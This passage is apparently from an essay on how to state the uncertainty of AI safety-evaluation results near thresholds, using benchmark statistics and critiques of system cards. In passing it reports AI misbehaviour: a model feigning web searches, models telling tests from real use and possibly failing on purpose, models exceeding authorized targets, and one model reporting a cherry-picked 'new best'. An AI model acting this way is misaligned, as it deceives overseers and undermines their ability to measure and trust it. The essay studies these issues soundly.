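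Here k is the number of sampled answers, and h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the modified model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a harmful output.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Many requests in the test set occasionally drew a harmful answer. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it answered each once with its most probable words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

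The estimate is correct on average, but it lacks the guarantee of an exact binomial bound. If the modified model almost never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original produces, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues compared their results with 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt and left out prompts for which those samples contained no harmful answer, so the check is weakest for the rarest outputs. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

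A rate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. They therefore used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the requests were all versions of the same 309 and were split at random, so both groups covered the same subjects. The result is better evidence about new wordings of known requests than about new requests.

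#### Very large samples of real use

A developer with many users can also make the sample much larger. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with earlier OpenAI models, removed the last answer, and had a new model write a replacement. Automated graders then searched the new answers for misbehavior. The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

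Before looking at the data on GPT-5.4's actual use, the researchers committed to a hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behavior occurred in more than about 0.003% of its answers. They assumed that their audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types. With Bonferroni's correction, the chance of missing each type can then be at most 0.5%. The chance of a type appearing fewer than ten times is that low if it appears about 20 times on average. In a sample of about 700,000 answers from real use after release, 20 appearances is a rate of 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. The audit found no new type.

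If the audit reliably detected even a single case, the same sample would give a bound of about 1 in 132,000. The assumption that it finds every behavior with ten cases is largely untested. Williams and colleagues support it with only one earlier behavior, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

Forecasts from simulated conversations can also be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Two cases in 100,000 answers, for example, would give a 95% upper bound of 6.3 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the two environments, which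 a larger sample would not fix.

Even these samples are too small for the rarest failures. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Showing that its rate is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million conversations without the failure.

### Showing that a model adds little

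Some dangers depend mainly on how much a model helps a person. An *uplift study* compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search, usually on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement, and designing the study to have at least 95% power to detect it at α = 5%.

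Raising power from the more usual 80% to 95% takes about 75% more participants. If 10% of people succeed without the model, detecting a rise to 50% with 95% power takes about 26 people in each group, while detecting a rise to 20% takes about 274, by the normal approximation for a one-sided test. The number of participants therefore depends far more on the smallest uplift considered important than on the power.

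If the study finds no significant uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues say researchers should run an *equivalence test* before claiming safety. The standard version uses two one-sided tests to check that the difference is above −m and below +m, where the margin m is the largest difference that would not matter. With each test at the 5% level, both pass when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the same procedure with a stricter 95% interval, and says researchers should declare the margin before running the experiment.

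Suppose that 12 of 100 people succeed with the model and 10 of 100 without it. The difference is two percentage points, with a 90% interval from −5.3 to 9.3. If the margin is five points, this result neither shows an uplift nor rules out an important one. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval is −0.3 to 4.3, which rules out an uplift of five points or more. Only the upper end of the interval matters for safety, so a one-sided test against +m fits the claim better than an equivalence test. A model that made people much worse at a dangerous task would fail the equivalence test.

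*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses equivalence tests to check whether a model's scores on safety benchmarks change when the software around it (the scaffold) changes. The researchers chose a margin of two points because they thought it was the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. Only four of the 12 comparisons passed. One type of scaffold changed the score on a test of social bias by −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 0.3, while another lowered it by 7.6 points. Averaged over the benchmarks, the first scaffold's effect was statistically significant but within the two-point margin, which shows that a difference can be real and still too small to matter.

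### When the model could have done better

All these bounds apply only to the conditions of the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can only establish lower limits on capability, because better tools, prompts or training may let the same model succeed where it failed before. In the paper's main example, GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on part of a cybersecurity test, and 71% after other researchers gave it better supporting software. If the first score had been five out of 100, its 95% upper bound would have been 10.2%. More trials with the original software would have moved the bound closer to 5%, even though the model could score 71% with better software.

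A bound can still be useful if it leaves enough room for the model's performance to improve. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues say that arguing a model is incapable of harm is conservative only when developers show a large margin of safety. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that confidence in such an argument should fall as results approach the threshold, and asks for evidence that testers got the best performance they could from the model. A larger margin requires more trials. To show that a model would stay below 20% even if better tools multiplied its success rate by 14, as in the cybersecurity example, a tester would have to show that its present rate is below about 1.4%. That takes about 210 trials with no successes, compared with 14 for the 20% threshold itself.

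Running more trials doesn't protect against a model that fails on purpose. A model could do this only if it could tell that it was being tested, and the cues are often plain. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it identified at least 98.9% of the records from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If a model holds back whenever it recognises a test, a run of 299 failures shows that it fails tests more than 99% of the time, but the 1% bound doesn't apply to its behaviour elsewhere.

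## How to write the statement in a report

Most published benchmark results come without any measure of uncertainty. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is rough because most papers had only one reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that had two. The review also leaves out company reports published without peer review, which contain most of the threshold claims that affect safety decisions.

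### Threshold claims in recent reports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a threshold of solving more than 50% of the problems in the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, averaged over ten runs. The model solved an average of 20.4 of the 45 problems, or 45.3%. Anthropic concluded that it remained below the threshold and gave no uncertainty for the score.

The model made ten attempts at each of 45 problems, and 204 of the 450 attempts succeeded. If the claim is about these 45 problems only, the standard error is at most 2.3 points and the one-sided 95% upper bound is at most 49.2%, so Anthropic's conclusion holds. If the claim is about similar problems in general, the standard error could be from 2.3 to 7.4 points, depending on how consistently the model solved or failed each problem. The probability that its accuracy is below 50% is then between 0.74 and 0.98, by the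 normal approximation with a flat prior. If the model was as consistent as the models Zhou and colleagues tested on programming problems, the probability would be about 0.76. Readers could have calculated the probability if Anthropic had published the number of successes on each problem.

Anthropic also added three problems to the 42 used in its earlier cards, but the threshold in the Sonnet 4.5 card still refers to 42. Depending on how Sonnet 4.5 did on the three added problems, its score on the original 42 could be between 41.4% and 48.6%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43.8% on those 42, so the published averages don't show which model did better on them.

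Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a trial where experts with PhDs wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic registered in advance that an average score more than twice the control group's would be an important signal. Participants with the model averaged 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's average. If their average had been about 0.01 higher, the ratio would have reached 2. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the group would need 100 participants to bring the standard error of its average down to 0.01. Fixing the threshold in advance was good practice, but Anthropic's written account gives neither group sizes nor an interval, so readers can't tell whether 1.97 is distinguishable from 2.

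Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a similarly close result, a score of 0.79 on one long virology task against a benchmark of 0.80. Rate limits kept the model from using a helpful outside service in 3.33% of trials. If that lowered the score of each affected trial by 0.3 points on the 0-to-1 scale, it would account for the whole gap.

For these biological tests, Anthropic reports the highest score from several *snapshots*, versions of the model saved at different points in training. This is cautious when a low score would be reassuring, but it biases the estimate upward. If four snapshots are equally capable, the highest of their four scores averages about one standard error above their true accuracy. The missing interval matters much less for the same model's score of 0.45 on the virology test with images, because that is about twice the expert average of 0.221.

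#### Twelve runs out of twelve

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, "in every completed run". Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth.

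The exact one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate after n successes in n runs is 0.05^(1/n), which is 77.9% for 12 out of 12 and 76.2% for 11 out of 11. So at the 5% level, the runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on this network more than 75% of the time, but not that it succeeds more than 80% of the time.

Counting GPT-6 Astra's stopped run as a failure would lower its bound from 76% to 66%. Leaving the run out is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to the model, but a report should state its rule for incomplete runs, preferably one chosen beforehand.

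These bounds describe repeated attempts on one network, so they give no error rate for other networks. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so the bounds also apply only to the models without those safeguards.

### When a policy relies less on thresholds

Anthropic has made its decisions depend less on results this close to a threshold. In the Opus 4.5 system card of November 2025, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which would let it avoid "difficult calls about edge cases" near its threshold for automated AI research.

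In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes the new version as placing less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. By the time of Sonnet 5, Anthropic said it might analyse a threshold in less detail if the necessary safeguards were already in place. The score of 0.79 therefore had little effect on the decision to apply protections against biological misuse. Anthropic applied them anyway, and wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes that threshold.

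This removes an artificial jump between 0.79 and 0.80, a difference that small tests can't resolve. But it leaves outsiders less to check, because they can't recalculate a judgment that overall risk is low the way anyone with the item results can recalculate whether a score is convincingly below 50%. The scores still inform that judgment, so they still need a statement of uncertainty.

### Unlabelled error bars

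A ± figure helps only if readers know what it stands for. It may be one standard error, the half-width of a 95% interval, or the standard deviation of individual results. For a score of 85 out of 100, the standard error is 3.6 points and the usual 95% interval runs from 78% to 92%. Readers who see "85% ± 3.6" and take it for the 95% interval will wrongly conclude that the interval excludes a threshold of 80%.

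The Sonnet 4.5 card has several unexplained ± figures. For example, the model scored 0.48 ± 0.08 on a set of creative biology questions. The probability that its accuracy exceeds a threshold of 0.40 is about 0.84 if 0.08 is a standard error, but about 0.98 if 0.08 is the half-width of a 95% interval.

Two of the card's comparisons give conflicting clues about what the ± figures mean. Sonnet 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.29% (± 0.22%) of harmful requests and Opus 4.1 to 98.76% (± 0.29%), a difference Anthropic calls a statistically significant improvement. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.02% (± 0.04%) of harmless requests and Sonnet 4 refused 0.15% (± 0.10%), a difference Anthropic calls within the margin of error. The table applies the ordinary test for two independent scores under each reading of the ± figures.

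| Comparison | Difference if ± is one standard error | Difference if ± is a 95% half-width | Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses | 1.5 standard errors | 2.9 standard errors | Significant |
| Refusals | 1.2 standard errors | 2.4 standard errors | Within the margin of error |

A difference of about two standard errors is significant at the usual 5% level. Under the first reading neither difference is significant, and under the second both are, so neither reading fits both descriptions. Both descriptions do fit a simpler check of whether the two error bars overlap, but that check is stricter than a test of the difference and often misses real differences. Anthropic may instead have used a paired test on shared prompts, and the normal approximation is poor for refusals this rare, but with a label readers would not have had to work out the meaning themselves.

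The same table of refusals includes a rate of 0.00% (± 0.00%). The usual formula gives this misleading zero-width error bar when a model never fails.

UK AISI labels its uncertainty better in a chart of progress through The Last Ones, an easier simulated network attack with 32 steps. In the caption, UK AISI states that each shaded band runs from the lowest to the highest result and gives the number of runs behind each line. Readers need both facts because fewer runs tend to produce a narrower range. For some models, the number of runs falls from 15 to 5 at larger computing budgets. If results are normally distributed, that drop alone narrows the band by about a third, which a reader without the caption could mistake for more consistent performance.

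A sentence explaining why an interval is wide can also help. In a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on NIST's website, the British and American institutes explain that its cyber score has a wider confidence interval than other models' scores because it comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Readers then know that the interval is wide because there is little evidence, and that more tasks would narrow it.

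### A probability, an interval or a curve

Evaluators disagree about the form of the statement even when everything is labelled. A single probability is the easiest to act on, since a decision-maker can compare it directly with the probability they require, given the consequences of a wrong decision. But it doesn't show how far the model's accuracy is from the threshold. With a flat prior, scores of 85 out of 100 and 815 out of 1,000 both give a probability of 0.88 that accuracy is above 80%. The first model could well have an accuracy of 88%, while the second is almost certainly within a few points of the threshold.

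The 95% credible intervals show this difference: 77% to 91% for the first model and 79% to 84% for the second. But both contain 80%, and many readers will conclude only that the result is "not significant". They have to work out for themselves that the threshold is near the low end of the interval and that the claim is therefore more likely true than false, which the evaluator could have told them.

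A curve gives the probability for every possible threshold. The table shows five points on the curve for each score, with a flat prior.

| Score | Above 70% | Above 75% | Above 80% | Above 85% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17/20 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 85/100 | >0.999 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 815/1,000 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.88 | 0.001 | <0.001 |
| 850/1,000 | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.48 | <0.001 |

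Reading across a row shows how strong the claim is and how far the model's accuracy is from the threshold. The two rows that match at 80% differ widely at 85%. A frequentist can draw a similar curve by plotting one minus the exact p-value against the threshold. That curve crosses 0.95 at the exact lower bound.

A curve showing the probability at each threshold takes up space, and it lets a developer pick the most flattering threshold afterwards. Evaluators can prevent this by naming the threshold before the test and marking it on the curve. Most reports are best served by one sentence that gives the probability and a bound, plus a short row of other thresholds in a table or appendix. The sentence supports the decision the evaluators had in mind, and the row helps readers who would choose a different threshold.

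### Margins around the threshold

A policy needs a decision rule to turn a statement of confidence into a decision. People who inspect manufactured goods have had to write such rules for decades. In 2012 the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology published JCGM 106, a guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a specification.

The guide distinguishes two limits that AI policies often treat as one. The *tolerance limit* applies to the item's true value and the *acceptance limit* to its measured value. If they are the same, the rule is *simple acceptance*, and an item measured exactly at the limit may have about an even chance of being out of specification. The alternative is to separate them with a *guard band*. In *guarded acceptance*, the inspector accepts an item only if its measured value is some distance inside the specification, so that few bad items pass. In *guarded rejection*,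 the inspector rejects an item only if its measured value is some distance outside, so that few good items fail.

Inspectors usually set the guard band to a multiple of the measurement uncertainty. If measurement errors are normally distributed and the band is two standard errors wide, an item exactly at the tolerance limit passes about 2.3% of the time.

In an AI evaluation, the threshold is the tolerance limit and the passing score is the acceptance limit. The exact test at the 5% level is a form of guarded acceptance because its passing score is above the threshold. For a threshold of 80%, the gap between the two, called the guard band, is 20 percentage points on 20 items, 7 on 100 items and 2.2 on 1,000 items.

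A policy could instead set a fixed margin, such as requiring a score five percentage points above the threshold. This is simple to explain, but the protection it gives depends on the length of the test. If the threshold is 80%, a model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% would score at least 85% on 41% of 20-item tests, but almost never on a 1,000-item test. The policy must therefore also set a minimum number of items.

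JCGM 106 also distinguishes the risk for one item from the risk for a whole production line. The *specific* risk is the probability that an accepted item with a particular measured value is bad. For a model that passes, this is one minus its exceedance probability. The *global* consumer's risk is the probability, before any measurement, that an item from the line will be bad and pass. In the earlier example of a developer with 900 models at exactly 80% and 100 at 90%, a passing score of 87 out of 100 gives a global consumer's risk of about 4%, because about 42 of the 1,000 models are bad models that pass. The global producer's risk is about 1%, because 12 good models fail.

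For a dangerous capability, the guard band should be below the threshold. It covers only sampling error, so an allowance for better tools or prompts must be added to it.

### A model statement

For the running example of 85 right answers out of 100, a report could use this wording:

> The model answered each of 100 questions once and got 85 right. The testers drew the questions independently from the question bank described in the appendix. Given a flat prior, the probability that the model's accuracy on questions from that bank is above 80% is 0.88. The exact one-sided 95% lower bound on that accuracy is 77.8%. The testers set the threshold and the number of questions before the test, and analysed the results once.

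The probability and the bound are consistent, although they may look contradictory. The evidence favours the claim, but not strongly enough for a rule that limits false passes to 5%. A writer who gives both should say which one determines the decision.

The conclusion in plain words should change with the size of the test, even though the observed accuracy is 85% in every row.

| Score | Exact 95% lower bound | p-value | Exceedance probability, flat prior | Conclusion in words |
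|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17/20 | 65.6% | 0.41 | 0.63 | The test is too short to show whether accuracy is above 80% |
| 85/100 | 77.8% | 0.13 | 0.88 | Accuracy is probably above 80%, but the test doesn't establish it |
| 850/1,000 | 83.0% | 0.00003 | >0.9999 | Accuracy is above 80% |

You can write "the model scored above 80%" for all three rows, but only the last row supports "the model is above 80%" without a qualification.

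### What to disclose

Each part of the model statement is there because leaving it out could change the conclusion. The table gives an example for each part.

| Disclose | Example of the difference it makes |
|---|---|
| Right answers (k) and items (n) | A score of 85% gives an exceedance probability of 0.63 on 20 items and over 0.9999 on 1,000 |
| Answers per item | The 450 attempts on SWE-bench problems have a standard error between 2.3 and 7.4 points for new problems |
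| Clusters | If 100 questions come from 20 passages and results are all right or all wrong within each, 0.88 falls to 0.63 |
| Population | Twelve successes on one network give no bound for other networks |
| Method | At the 5% level, 19 out of 20 passes an 80% threshold with Wilson's bound and fails with the exact one |
| Prior | After 17 out of 20, four different priors give probabilities from 0.38 to 0.91 |
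| "Above" or "at least" | For 17 out of 20, the bootstrap share is 0.65 for "above" and 0.83 for "at least" |
| When the testers set the threshold | A developer who sees the score first can choose a line just below it |
| Looks at the data | Extending a test twice after bad results can raise a 5% false-pass rate to 9% |
| Selection and missing runs | The best of four equal snapshots scores about one standard error too high |

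The population is often the hardest part of the statement to specify. Bean and colleagues found that only 7.0% of the papers they reviewed used random sampling alone to choose items. Another 12.3% used only data that was easily available. In such cases, a report can describe how the testers found the items and what kind of new item would be comparable. If it can't, it should limit the claim to the items in the test.

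The report should say why the evaluation stopped as well as how many times the evaluators looked at the data, because the reason for stopping also matters. AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping because an estimate is precise is usually less harmful than stopping because it is favourable. But the measure of precision matters, because a rule based on the usual standard error could stop after five right answers in a row.

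An unreported search can make an ordinary result look good. *Section 2* describes how Claude Mythos Preview ran about 160 experiments with identical code and recorded a result about two standard deviations above average as a "new best". If the results were independent and normally distributed, at least one of 160 would be that high about 97% of the time. The recorded number was accurate, but readers couldn't interpret it without knowing the number of attempts.

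### Two statements rewritten

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so "in 0% of cases". A reader can't calculate an upper bound on the true rate from 0% without knowing the number of cases. The 95% upper bound would be 13.9% after 20 independent cases but 0.3% after 1,000.

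If there had been 200 cases, a number invented here for illustration, a better version would be:

> GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized target in all 200 cases, each based on a different task and run once without production safeguards. For tasks of this kind, the exact 95% upper bound on its rate of going beyond the target is 1.5%.

This version is still favourable to the model. It also shows a company with a million such tasks that the result doesn't rule out thousands of failures.

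The second statement is Anthropic's on SWE-bench, that Sonnet 4.5 solved an average of 20.4 of 45 problems and remained below the threshold of 22.5. The score is clear and the threshold is explicit, so it needs only a scope and a measure of uncertainty:

> Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 204 of 450 attempts (45.3%), ten on each of 45 problems. Its true pass rate on these problems is below the 50% threshold (95% upper bound at most 49.2%). The results do not establish that its pass rate would be below 50% on new problems of similar difficulty.

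The last sentence matters because these 45 problems are only a sample. Anthropic uses the threshold to judge whether the model can reliably complete most software tasks that would take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours. With the results for each problem, the report could replace the last sentence with a second bound.

### Comparison with reporting standards

Two recent documents call for much of the same information. NIST's AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft, covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing a benchmark to writing the final report. It advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share the details readers need to interpret a result, and qualify their claims.

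STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a narrower standard for what AI companies should disclose about evaluations in their model reports. Its first version covers chemical and biological tests. The proposal draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and includes a three-page template. Under the standard, companies should report the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty along with scores. They should also explain how a test relates to the threat and how the results informed their conclusions, which a statistical statement cannot do.

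Bean and colleagues' checklist for benchmark creators includes reporting the sample size, justifying its statistical power and giving uncertainty estimates for all primary scores.

Following any of these would have put an interval next to the 45.3% on SWE-bench, but an evaluator can report an interval without working out what it implies for a threshold. The disclosures most specific to threshold claims are the choice between "above" and "at least", the date of the threshold, the number of looks at the data and, for an exceedance probability, the prior. A developer could add these to a STREAM template in a line or two.
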